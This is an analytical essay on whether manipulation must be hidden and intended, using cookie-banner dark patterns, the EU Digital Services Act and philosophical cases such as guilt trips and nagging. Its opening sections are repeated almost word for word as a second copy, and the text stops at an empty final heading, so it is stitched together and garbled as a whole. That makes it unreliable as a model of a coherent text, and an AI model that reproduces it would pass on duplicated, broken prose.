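# Intent and Hiddenness in Manipulation, and Their Role in Regulating Interface Design

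## Manipulation, interface design and the two disputed conditions

Manipulation is a way of influencing a person's choice that most writers distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion. Much of the disagreement about its exact definition concerns two proposed conditions: that the influence must be hidden from the person it affects, and that someone must intend it. The dispute matters in practice because lawmakers have begun to ban websites and apps that manipulate their users.

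Cookie banners, which ask a website's visitors for permission to store tracking files on their devices, are a convenient test case. Suppose a banner has a large, bright "Agree to all" button next to a grey "Other options" link. To refuse, a visitor has to follow the link, find the settings and switch the cookies off. Steering of this general sort is common. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the top 500 German websites in which 86% of the banners that offered a "reject" option used visual nudging towards acceptance.

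Whether this banner manipulates the visitor depends on what manipulation requires. Nothing on the banner is false, and the visitor can still refuse. The visitor can see the button but may not notice the effect of its colour and position. The designer may have wanted more consents, or may have copied a template without thinking about it. Brenncke (2023) reports in *Regulating Dark Patterns* that scholars commonly recognise intention and hiddenness as necessary elements of manipulation. If both are necessary, a banner copied without thought does not manipulate anyone, and neither does a banner when every visitor understands how it works.

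Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platform interfaces that manipulate users, but Brenncke points out that neither the act's recitals nor its legislative history define "manipulate". Each condition a court adds to the definition therefore narrows the ban. An intent condition would require a regulator to show a purpose behind the interface, and a hiddenness condition would exclude a pop-up that is openly annoying.

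### Persuasion, coercion, deception, manipulation

Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons and leaving the decision to them. A physician who explains why a drug is medically necessary is persuading the patient to take it.

In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines coercion as involving the threat or use of force. The standard example is a thief who says "your money or your life." The victim has an alternative, but a terrible one. Coercion is usually blunt and open, because a threat works only if the victim notices it.

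Deceiving people means intentionally causing them to hold false beliefs. Lying is one way to do this, but people can also deceive without saying anything false. Sunstein gives the example of a seller who advertises an airline ticket at "just $199" without mentioning the fees that bring the total to $299.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) takes an example of manipulation from the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A physician makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is still not convinced that the drug is the best course, but agrees to take it to stay on good terms with the physician. The physician neither gives the patient a medical reason nor makes refusal overwhelmingly difficult.

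In everyday use, "manipulation" covers a variety of tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, exaggeration, charm, and making people doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the manipulator's. Some of these work by trickery and overlap with deception, while others work by pressure and seem more like mild coercion. A definition of manipulation has to explain what these tactics have in common.

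Not all influence other than persuasion and coercion is manipulation. Dressing up for a job interview gives the interviewer little rational basis for a conclusion about the candidate, and it coerces nobody, yet it would be odd to call it manipulation. Frightening pictures of the dangers of smoking are a similar case, at least when the viewer already knows the facts. Some further feature must distinguish manipulation from these harmless or at least debatable influences, and hiddenness and intent are two candidates.

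Manipulation is easier to distinguish from coercion. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that manipulation leaves a person's options intact but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The cookie banner fits the first half of this description, since anyone who looks for the option to refuse can still find it. Whether it fits the second half depends on how the design affects the visitor's decision.

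### How an interface changes a choice

Choice architecture is the way options and information are arranged for the person choosing. Online, it includes the position, size and colour of a button, which option is already selected when the page loads, and how many steps it takes to cancel a subscription. Every interface has some choice architecture, just as a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level.

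Some defenders of gentle steering argue that because some influence is unavoidable, deliberately choosing which one cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an analogy. Passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival job candidate out of the door just as it closes. The analogy shows that the inevitability of some influence does not justify every deliberate use of it, but it does not show which uses are manipulative.

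Arrangement matters because real people differ from the ideal decision-maker of economic theory. A consumer bias is a systematic departure from a standard of good decision-making, usually rational choice theory, the economists' model of an agent whose beliefs and choices are optimal. Because a bias is systematic, a firm can predict it and design for it, which it cannot do with random mistakes.

Brenncke (2023), in *A Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law*, tests whether a design relies on a bias by asking whether a perfectly rational consumer would ignore it. No bias is involved if the effect on behaviour comes entirely from a change in the available options, a change in economic incentives, plain factual information or rational argument. A discount would influence a rational consumer, but the colour of an "Agree" button should not, so a colour that raises the acceptance rate presumably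 relies on a bias. The test is harder to apply to the extra steps needed to refuse. Brenncke holds that a rational agent may disregard small amounts of time and effort, which seems right for one extra click but less obviously right for a banner that makes visitors switch off fifty toggles one at a time. A rational person who cares only slightly about cookies might well give up.

Three features of choice architecture come up again and again:

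- A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. When a flight-booking site pre-ticks the box for travel insurance, a buyer who overlooks the box, or does not bother with it, pays for insurance. (Some buyers keep a default because they want it, so a default does not always exploit a bias.)
- Framing is the choice between equivalent descriptions of the same facts. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than if they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate.
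- Salience is how much something stands out. Consumers do not usually reflect on whether the size or colour of a button affects them, and if "Agree" is prominent enough they may not realise that they can refuse.

Psychologists often explain such effects by distinguishing fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. Salience and framing seem to work mostly on automatic thinking. Brenncke cautions that biases do not map perfectly onto automatic thinking, because later research has found that reflective thinking can produce them too.

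*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) measured how banner design affects cookie choices in a field experiment with 563 users in the United States. Each user installed a browser extension that showed cookie banners in one of six designs, chosen at random for each website, and passed the user's choice on to the site where technically possible. Users first visited 20 assigned websites, then browsed as usual for a week. When the banner showed "accept all", "reject all" and "settings" without favouring either accepting or rejecting, users accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% of the time in ordinary browsing.

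Hiding "reject all" behind the settings button cut the rejection rate by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites, from a base of 24%, and by 9.4 points in ordinary browsing, from a base of 14%. Only about half of the lost rejections became acceptances of all cookies. In the other cases, users closed the banner or accepted some of the cookies. The visual changes, placing "accept all" at the top and greying out the alternatives, raised acceptance by only about 3 points, and in ordinary browsing the greying had no detectable effect beyond that of position.

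In the banner described above, then, the missing refusal button probably has most of the effect and the bright colour has little. I would not rely too heavily on the exact numbers for Europe, since most Americans see fewer of these banners.

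## Manipulation, interface design and the two disputed conditions

Manipulation is a way of influencing a person's choice that most writers distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion. Much of their disagreement about its exact definition concerns two proposed conditions: that the influence must be hidden from the person it affects, and that someone must intend it. The dispute matters in practice because lawmakers have begun to ban websites and apps that manipulate their users.

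A cookie banner, the box in which a website's operator asks visitors for permission to store tracking files on their devices, is a convenient test case. Suppose a banner has a large, bright button reading "Agree to all" next to a grey link reading "Other options". Anyone who wants to refuse has to follow the link, find the settings and switch the cookies off. Steering of this general sort is common. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the top 500 German websites in which 86% of the banners that offered a "reject" option used visual nudging towards acceptance.

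According to *Regulating Dark Patterns* (Brenncke, 2023), scholars commonly recognise intention and hiddenness as necessary elements of manipulation. Nothing on this banner is false, and the visitor can still refuse. The button is in plain sight, but the visitor may not notice how its colour and position influence them. The designer may have wanted more consents, or may have copied a template without thinking about it. If the scholars are right, the banner manipulates nobody if the designer copied it thoughtlessly or if every visitor sees how it works.

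Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platform interfaces that manipulate users, but Brenncke points out that neither the act's recitals nor its legislative history defines the word. Each condition a court adds to the definition of "manipulate" narrows the ban. An intent condition would require a regulator to show a purpose behind the design, and a hiddenness condition would exclude a pop-up that is openly annoying.

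### Persuasion, coercion, deception, manipulation

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons and leaving the decision to them, as a physician does when explaining to a patient why a drug is medically necessary.

In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines coercion as involving the threat or use of force. The standard example is a thief who says "your money or your life." The victim has an alternative, but a terrible one. Coercion is usually blunt and open, since a threat works only if the victim notices it.

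To deceive people is to intentionally cause them to hold false beliefs. Lying is one way to do this, but it is also possible to deceive without saying anything false. Sunstein gives the example of a seller who advertises an airline ticket at "just $199" without mentioning the fees that bring the total to $299.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes an example of manipulation from the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but agrees to take it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor has not given the patient a medical reason or made refusal overwhelmingly difficult.

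Ordinary speakers use the word "manipulation" for a wide mix of tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, exaggeration, charm, and making people doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the manipulator's. Some of these work by trickery and overlap with deception, while others work by pressure and resemble coercion but are milder. A general definition has to explain what they have in common.

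A definition of manipulation as any influence other than persuasion or coercion is too broad. Dressing up for a job interview gives the interviewer little rational basis for a conclusion about the candidate and coerces nobody, yet it would be odd to call it manipulation. Frightening pictures of the dangers of smoking are a similar case, at least when the viewer already knows the facts. Some further feature has to separate manipulation from these influences, and hiddenness and intent are two candidates.

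Manipulation is easier to distinguish from coercion. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The cookie banner fits the first half of this description, since visitors can still refuse if they look for the option. Whether it also fits the second half depends on how the design affects the visitor's decision.

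### How an interface changes a choice

Choice architecture is the layout of options and information that a person faces when choosing. Online it includes the position, size and colour of a button, the option already ticked when the page loads, and the number of steps to cancel a subscription. Every interface has some choice architecture, just as every cafeteria has to put some food at eye level.

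Some defenders of gentle steering argue that because some influence is unavoidable, deliberately choosing which influence to exert cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival job candidate out of the door just as it closes. The example shows that unavoidable influence does not justify every deliberate use of influence, but not which uses are manipulative.

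Arrangement matters because real people differ from the ideal decision-maker of economic theory. A consumer bias is a systematic departure from a standard of good decision-making, usually rational choice theory, which models an agent whose beliefs and choices are optimal. Because a bias is systematic, a firm can predict it and design for it, which it cannot do with random mistakes.

Brenncke (2023), in *A Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law*, proposes that a design relies on a bias if a perfectly rational consumer would ignore it. A design does not take advantage of a bias if it affects behaviour only by changing the available options or economic incentives, or through plain factual information or rational argument. A discount, for example, works on rational consumers too. The colour of an "Agree" button should not affect them, so if it raises the acceptance rate, the design presumably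 relies on a bias. Extra steps needed to refuse are harder to classify. Brenncke holds that a rational agent may disregard the extra time and effort. This seems right for one extra click, but less obviously so for a banner that makes visitors switch off fifty toggles one at a time, because a rational person who cares only slightly about cookies might well give up.

Much of the discussion concerns a few features of choice architecture:

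- A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. When a flight-booking site pre-ticks the box for travel insurance, a buyer who overlooks the box pays for insurance. (Some buyers keep a default because they want it, so a default does not always exploit a bias.)
- Framing is the choice between equivalent descriptions of the same facts. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than if they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate.
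- Salience is how much something stands out. Consumers do not usually reflect on whether the size or colour of a button affects them, and if "Agree" is prominent enough they may not even realise that they can refuse.

Psychologists often explain such effects by distinguishing fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. Salience and framing seem to work mostly on automatic thinking. Brenncke cautions, however, that later research found that reflective thinking can also produce biases.

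*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) measured how much the design of cookie banners affects users' choices, in a field experiment with 563 users in the United States. Each user installed a browser extension that displayed cookie banners in one of six designs, chosen at random for each website. The extension passed the user's choice on to the site where this was technically possible. Users first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. When the banner showed "accept all", "reject all" and "settings" without pushing users either way, they accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% in ordinary browsing.

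Hiding "reject all" behind the settings button cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites, from a base of 24%, and by 9.4 points in ordinary browsing, from a base of 14%. Only about half of the lost rejections became acceptances; other users closed the banner or accepted some of the cookies. Visual changes had a much smaller effect. Placing "accept all" at the top and greying out the alternatives raised acceptance by about 3 points, and in ordinary browsing the greying had no detectable effect beyond that of position.

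So on the banner with the bright button, the missing refusal option probably accounts for most of the effect and the colour for little of it. The exact numbers may not apply to Europe, since most Americans see fewer of these banners. Farronato and colleagues also found that, in ordinary browsing, users closed the neutral banner without choosing 22% of the time. Just over half of participants (52.2%) believed that closing it rejects cookies, but on most American websites closing it accepts them.

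Interfaces that steer people in such ways are popularly called "dark patterns" or "deceptive patterns". Trzaskowski (2024), in *Manipulation by design*, quotes a well-known definition of them as tricks that make people do things they did not mean to, such as buying something or signing up. Brenncke limits the term to online choice architectures that exploit behavioural biases, which excludes coercion, and does not assume that the law should prohibit all of them. The narrower sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether a particular dark pattern manipulates anyone.

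### Necessary conditions and counterexamples

A necessary condition must hold for a term to apply. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor but not sufficient, since unmarried women are not bachelors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives an example of a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. By the traditional definition, Cockneys are all and only those people born within the sound of Bow Bells.

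One clear case of open manipulation would show that hiddenness is not a necessary condition of manipulation, even if most manipulation is hidden. More examples of hidden manipulation would not answer this counterexample.

A counterexample to a definition of manipulation needs a clear case, and people can dispute whether a case is clear. Sunstein, for example, mentions a doctor who manipulates a patient to reduce a serious risk to the patient's health. If this is manipulation and the patient ends up better off, the proposal that manipulation always harms its target seems false. But a defender of the proposal can deny that the doctor manipulates, or reply that the patient's control over the decision is harmed. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), call this way of testing definitions the method of cases. Its main evidence is people's intuitions about when the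 word "manipulation" applies, and there is no independent standard to check them against. A counterexample to the hiddenness or intent condition is therefore only as strong as the judgment that the case is manipulation, and a slightly weaker version of the condition may survive it.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Philosophers separate two questions about manipulation that people tend to merge in ordinary talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). Because calling someone manipulative is usually a criticism, wrongness can seem to be part of the definition. "Manipulative" would then be like "cruel", a word that both describes and condemns.

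Sunstein prefers to define manipulation first and judge it afterwards, because a manipulative act might be good. Jongepier and Klenk discuss a possible example from the philosopher Allen Wood, in which a politician silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security, and the audience might well applaud. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the circumstances. A common intermediate position is that it is wrong pro tanto, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is would be justified, though it would have been better to get the answer by other means.

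The two answers still constrain each other. If manipulation is defined as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then it is always wrong to influence people by, for example, dressing well.

Hiddenness and intent can help define manipulation, explain what makes it wrong, or both. Someone who thinks manipulation can be open, and so leaves hiddenness out of the definition, might still think hidden manipulation is worse because its target gets no chance to object. Brenncke treats the two conditions as necessary elements of manipulation and also as part of the explanation of why manipulative interference with a consumer's autonomy is serious enough to prohibit. A case of open or unintended manipulation would directly threaten the claim that both conditions are necessary, but the claim about seriousness needs a separate argument.

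Until recently, philosophers seldom studied manipulation in its own right. It came up mostly in work on consent, such as Faden, Beauchamp and King's 1986 book on informed consent, and in arguments about advertising. Interest grew when Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed "nudges", subtle, non-coercive influences meant to get people to make better choices, and critics asked whether nudges that exploit biases are manipulative. The same question then arose about online platforms, on a much larger scale. In 2012, for instance, Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week and found that people who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer themselves.

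Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation as hidden influence has been especially influential. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a paper of theirs, traces the growth of public concern to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which began to emerge in 2016 and involved the personal data of about 87 million Facebook users. In 2022, Jongepier and Klenk still described the literature as relatively scarce. In 2025, Robert Noggle, Shlomo Cohen and Sunstein each published a book on manipulation, and they disagree even about whether it has a precise definition.

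## Whether manipulation must be hidden

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their "decision-making vulnerabilities", which include cognitive biases. An influence is covert, or hidden, if people do not notice how it affects them and could not easily find out, even if they tried to understand what was shaping their decision. Supermarket music that a shopper has stopped noticing is not hidden in this sense, because the shopper would hear it again if they paid attention, but its effect on how fast they walk might be hidden.

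*Online Manipulation*, a law review article that the same scholars published that year, words the definition slightly differently (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019). It counts an influence as hidden if the target is unaware of it *or* if it thwarts the target's ability to become aware of it. Under this wording, the forgotten music is hidden after all. The difference matters because many buyers overlook a pre-ticked insurance box that any buyer could find, and the box is hidden from them under this wording but not under the other.

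Both papers hold that manipulation succeeds only if it stays hidden. The law review article compares manipulation to deception. Someone who asserts a falsehood has lied whether or not the listener believes it, but has deceived the listener only if the listener does believe it. Similarly, a salesman whose customer sees through his pitch has tried and failed to manipulate the customer. Others may still call him manipulative, meaning that he often tries to manipulate people. Because it is hard to find out what each target was thinking, Susser and colleagues mostly assess "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

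### What has to be hidden

A target can be unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of the influencer's intention. If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, viewers would not know that anything had influenced them. A mechanism can be hidden even when the influence is visible. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with tranquillity. Customers see the colour but do not realise that it makes them think the pills are more potent. An "Agree" button whose colour attracts clicks works in much the same way. In Shakespeare's play, Othello knows that Iago is advising him and follows the advice, but mistakes Iago's intention and takes him for a friend.

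In an early version of the hiddenness condition, the political theorist Ware (1981) argues in *The Concept of Manipulation* that one person manipulates another only if the target does not know about the influence or does not understand how it works. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour in a way that succeeds "only because the person is unaware" of what is happening. This adds the claim that the target's ignorance helps cause the influence to succeed, so the description does not fit a buyer who would have kept the travel insurance even after understanding the effect of the pre-ticked box. Strudler calls the description sufficient but not exhaustive, which leaves room for other kinds of manipulation, possibly including open ones.

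Other writers require only that the intention be hidden. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. On this view, the influence itself may be obvious, as long as the manipulator pretends to have a different aim. Ware mentions an older tradition in political science, which includes David Easton, that identifies manipulation by the power holder's concealment of his intent.

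Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, describes a lobbying organisation that prints marketing materials to look like utility bills so that people will pay attention to them. Anyone who reads the materials finds out what they are, but the organisation can say that it just liked the layout. Whitfield's definition says that manipulators use methods that "obscure and render deniable" their intentions towards the target, but at times Whitfield requires only plausible deniability.

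Plausible deniability is a weaker condition than hiddenness, and arguably a different one. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, finds it in political dogwhistles, coded phrases that a speaker can always claim to have meant innocently. A listener may be quite sure what the speaker meant but unable to prove it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, asks to whom the intention must be deniable and how plausible the denial must be.

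Susser and colleagues' definition concerns the influence and its mechanism, but some of their examples depend on intention. Sunstein had objected that hiddenness is too difficult to spell out. If a government puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packs, must it also disclose the psychology that makes them effective? Susser and colleagues reply that it need not, because the average person can tell why the warnings are there and roughly how they work. But they say the influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers. Yet smokers would still see the warnings and feel the disgust, and only the motive would be secret. If a secret motive is enough to make an influence hidden, it becomes much easier to find something hidden in almost any case.

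### Why hiddenness seems necessary

Susser and colleagues start from how people feel when they discover that someone has manipulated them, which is played, like a puppet. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Persuasion and coercion leave people's conscious decision-making intact. A manager at a car dealership who wants her staff to work late can argue that they will earn more commission, offer overtime pay, or threaten their jobs. In each case the staff understand what she is doing and can later explain why they stayed.
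2. Manipulation interferes with conscious decision-making, and so takes away part of the target's authorship of the decision.
3. When people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can weigh that fact like any other, and the decision they reach is their own.
4. So an influence that the target knows about is not manipulation.

They illustrate the argument with a martini lover who ought not to drink. Some friends, who do not want to feel like lushes, parade the finest martinis in front of her, and she has one. Other friends hear that she is planning an evening of drinking and post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. Unaware that they are trying to influence her, she decides not to drink. According to Susser and colleagues, only the friends who posted the articles manipulate her, even though they steer her towards what she agrees is the better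 decision.

That verdict is debatable. Presumably the articles are accurate and relevant to something she worries about, and she bases her decision on them. She does not know why her friends posted them, so this is another example in which only the intention is hidden.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. People who know about an influence can take it into account, but they can't necessarily cancel it. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Zaire, an online marketer who is an expert in behavioural targeting. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. How often people are swayed by influences they know about is an empirical question, but step 3 is too strong if it happens even sometimes.

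Step 2 may also be too strong. A person who gives in to a guilt trip often knows exactly why, and could explain it afterwards as easily as the car dealer's staff could. Anyone who thinks guilt trips are manipulation will therefore deny that manipulation always takes away authorship in this sense.

### The demarcation dilemma and the pressure view

Klenk rejects the hiddenness condition but thinks its biggest advantage is that it avoids what Klenk calls the demarcation dilemma. Manipulators seem to have some control over their targets, as coercers do, yet people commonly assume that manipulation leaves its target more freedom than coercion does. Suppose the target sees the influence clearly. If she goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it or how it differs from persuasion. If she does not, the influence has overridden her agency and looks like coercion. Either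 way, there is nothing distinct to call manipulation. Hidden influence avoids this problem because the target can go along willingly without knowing what is steering her.

The dilemma, though, leaves out choices that are neither willing nor coerced. Suppose a teenager takes a cigarette after his friends have called him a coward for the third time. He does not want it, and nobody has convinced him that he should take it. He could have refused, but he gives in because refusing has become unpleasant. This is recognisably a choice, and his parents could reasonably hold him responsible for it.

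Writers who treat manipulation as pressure place it between rational persuasion, which exerts none, and coercion, which exerts a great deal. The doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses the drug belongs in the middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a similar scale, from outright compulsion to simple requests, in Joel Feinberg's work. To separate manipulation from coercion, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver proposed that coercion involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person not to give in, a standard that nagging rarely meets.

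Most of these writers claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure, but that is enough to test the hiddenness condition. People normally notice when someone puts pressure on them, so if any non-coercive pressure is manipulation, manipulation need not be hidden.

The pressure view needs a restriction. A customer who threatens to buy a car elsewhere puts pressure on the dealer, but that is ordinary bargaining. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow suggested that pressure is manipulative only if the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. On this account, the guilt trip is still manipulative but the customer's threat is not. But the restriction also makes manipulation more like coercion again, since a target who cannot resist has no real choice. A safer version would say only that the weakness makes resisting harder.

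### Cases of open manipulation

The philosopher Anne Barnhill, whom Klenk quotes, describes a father, Mike, whose daughter Janice has booked a trip to New York City. Mike thinks the city is too dangerous, so he keeps telling her all weekend that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He knows how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels the trip. Barnhill holds that guilt trips like this can be perfectly obvious. Klenk adds that Janice would probably react the same way if Mike admitted what he was doing.

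This counterexample is good but not decisive. Mike thinks it is appropriate for Janice to feel guilty, and his fear may well be real. A daughter might want to know that her holiday will terrify her parents, and telling her once would just give her a reason. One of Cohen's cases avoids this difficulty. A mother brings up everything she went through in raising her daughter to change a trivial decision that is none of the mother's business. The daughter easily sees through this but reluctantly admits that it tends to work on her anyway.

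In a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, two colleagues are up for the same promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, hoping that a relapse will disqualify her. He makes no secret of this. After a stressful event she relapses, begins to miss work and loses the promotion. Klenk finds the rival's behaviour clearly manipulative, but it is also vicious, and some of the reaction to the case may be to the viciousness. The friends with the martinis do much the same thing for a pettier reason, and Susser and colleagues answer "Surely not" when they ask whether those friends manipulate anyone.

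In Rudinow's best-known case, which Noggle retells, only one of the two victims is deceived. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. He does so, and the police who talk him down, believing that he might kill himself, suggest that the clinic keep him overnight. The officer knows exactly what Smith is doing but admits him anyway. Rudinow thought it beyond question that Smith manipulates both the police and the officer. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could answer that Smith tricks the police but leaves the officer no acceptable alternative, which is close to coercion.

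Nagging and peer pressure are harder to reconcile with the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Nagging has to be noticed to count as nagging, and when a child nags for an ice cream, the parents can see both the method and the aim. The same is true when teenagers press a friend to smoke. Secrecy would not help much, because the discomfort of refusing depends on knowing what the others want.

### How defenders of the condition reply

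Susser and colleagues reply to Barnhill and Gorin that a target who cannot resist an open influence has been coerced, while one who can resist but does not has acted on bad reasons. They conclude that neither target has been manipulated, because neither has lost authorship of the decision.

The first half of this answer stretches the word "coercion", because the alcoholic's colleague makes no threat, uses no force and leaves her free to order water. Cohen raises several further objections to Bělohrad, who also treats open manipulation as coercion. The objections use open seduction as the test case. Coercion normally excuses people, but it would be "a laughable line of defense" for an adulterer to plead that someone had openly seduced him. If open seduction were coercion, sex that followed it would count as sex without consent. A wife who seduces her husband to keep him at home, and a husband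 who then pretends to be going out so that she will do it again, would be coercing each other. Drug companies would be coercing doctors whenever an attractive sales representative paid them attention.

Cohen also argues, more generally, that people normally have more control over their response to an influence when they see it for what it is. So if open seduction were coercive, hidden seduction should be even more coercive.

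This refutes the claim that all open manipulation is coercion, but Susser and colleagues can still say that the adulterer acted on bad reasons. A person can act on bad reasons and still be manipulated, however. On Noggle's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, for instance by making them want what they have no reason to want. Someone who holds that view can agree that the alcoholic acted on a bad reason and add that her colleague manipulated her into it. Susser and colleagues need the premise about authorship to rule this out, and the open cases put that premise in doubt.

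Ware considers parents who say that they knew what their little boy was trying to get them to do, but that he "really knows how to manipulate both his parents". Ware insists that this is not manipulation. The parents may have been victims of moral blackmail, but they understood what the child was doing and cannot reduce their responsibility by claiming that he manipulated them. Ware seems right that the claim is a poor excuse for someone who saw what was happening, but it could still be true. The parents' remark is also evidence against Ware, since ordinary speakers use the word this way.

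Another reply is that open tempters and guilt-trippers usually try to hide what they are doing and fail. Susser and colleagues suspect that this is why people call such behaviour manipulative. That probably explains many real cases, including the salesman with the transparent patter. But the colleague in Gorin's example does not try to hide anything, and neither does a nagging child.

The remaining reply is that something stays hidden even in the open cases. Bělohrad thinks it is the manipulator's intention. As Cohen reports his argument, the test is whether the manipulator could be fully explicit and still succeed, not whether the target can see through the manipulator. Cohen answers that a mother who merely announced that she could make her daughter feel guilty would not be doing the thing that produces the guilt. The announcement would fail because it replaced that behaviour, not because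 it revealed her intention. Cohen also mentions open-label placebos, pills that seem to help patients even when the doctor explains that they are placebos. They show that an influence can survive full disclosure, though it is odd to call them manipulation when the patient has agreed to take them. Noggle makes a simpler point. People usually have reason to hide an intention to do anything objectionable, including stealing a car, but that does not make car theft essentially covert.

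A defender could say that the mechanism stays hidden, because Janice does not understand how guilt works on her. This reply depends on how much understanding the condition requires. If Janice has to know the psychology in detail, nearly all influence is hidden, including much rational persuasion, because few people know in detail why an argument convinces them. If a rough idea is enough, as Susser and colleagues say about the cigarette warnings, then Janice and the recovering alcoholic both understand enough, and the influence on them is not hidden. A standard in between may give the desired answers, but people would have to accept it without already having decided which cases are manipulation.

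Klenk objects to the hiddenness condition without relying on cases. The condition implies that if the target had uncovered the influence, there would have been no manipulation. Klenk thinks that whether an act is manipulation should depend on what the manipulator does, not on whether the target spots it. The condition also suggests that targets who could have uncovered the influence are partly to blame, and it encourages governments to educate the public when they ought to be regulating the manipulators.

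This objection is weaker than the cases. A speaker whose listener sees through a lie has still lied, even though no one was deceived. A defender of the hiddenness condition can likewise distinguish attempted from successful manipulation and blame the manipulator for the attempt. People are also not at fault for being defrauded merely because they could have spotted the fraud. A government that accepts the condition can still regulate manipulative practices, which Susser and colleagues identify by the effects a reasonable person should expect them to have. Klenk considers a weaker condition, on which manipulation is attempted hidden influence, and agrees that it would avoid the conceptual and moral problems. The weaker condition would still not account for nagging.

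Manipulation, in the ordinary sense of the word, probably does not have to be hidden. Nagging is the clearest case. People readily call it manipulative, although the influence, the mechanism and the aim are all in the open and it falls well short of coercion. Those who think manipulation must be hidden can still reserve the word for covert influence, on the ground that covert influence is the main worry online. That would be a reasonable technical definition, but they would have to show that it is useful, because the ordinary meaning of "manipulate" does not support it.

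Even so, Noggle thinks that covert manipulation is probably more pernicious than overt manipulation, other things being equal, partly because it is harder to resist or guard against. In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea first use other conditions to decide whether an influence is manipulative, then use a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative it is.

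### Hidden influence that is not manipulation

Hiddenness is not sufficient for manipulation either. A nurse assisting at an operation affects a patient who is not paying attention to the nurse, but Klenk notes that the nurse is not trying to hide anything and manipulates nobody. People also commonly hide their intentions without manipulating anyone. Cohen observes that buyers do not manipulate a vendor merely by keeping quiet about why they want the product.

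Susser and colleagues accept that people never see everything that shapes their decisions, and restrict manipulation to cases where someone intends the influence to be hidden. This handles the example of the nurse, but perhaps not every example. Road planners sometimes plant trees closer together on a bend so that drivers will slow down without knowing why. The planners intend the effect and rely on drivers not thinking about it. Many people would hesitate to call this manipulation, and those who do would rarely object to it.

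Susser and colleagues also say that hidden nudges are manipulative if they exploit vulnerabilities. They think most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend are transparent and correct such weaknesses. The trees remain a borderline case because they use one quirk of perception to protect drivers from another, the tendency to take bends too fast. Whether this exploits a vulnerability or corrects one depends partly on whose interests the influence serves, which cannot be determined from hiddenness alone.

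### Guilt-laden buttons, repeated pop-ups and pre-selected options

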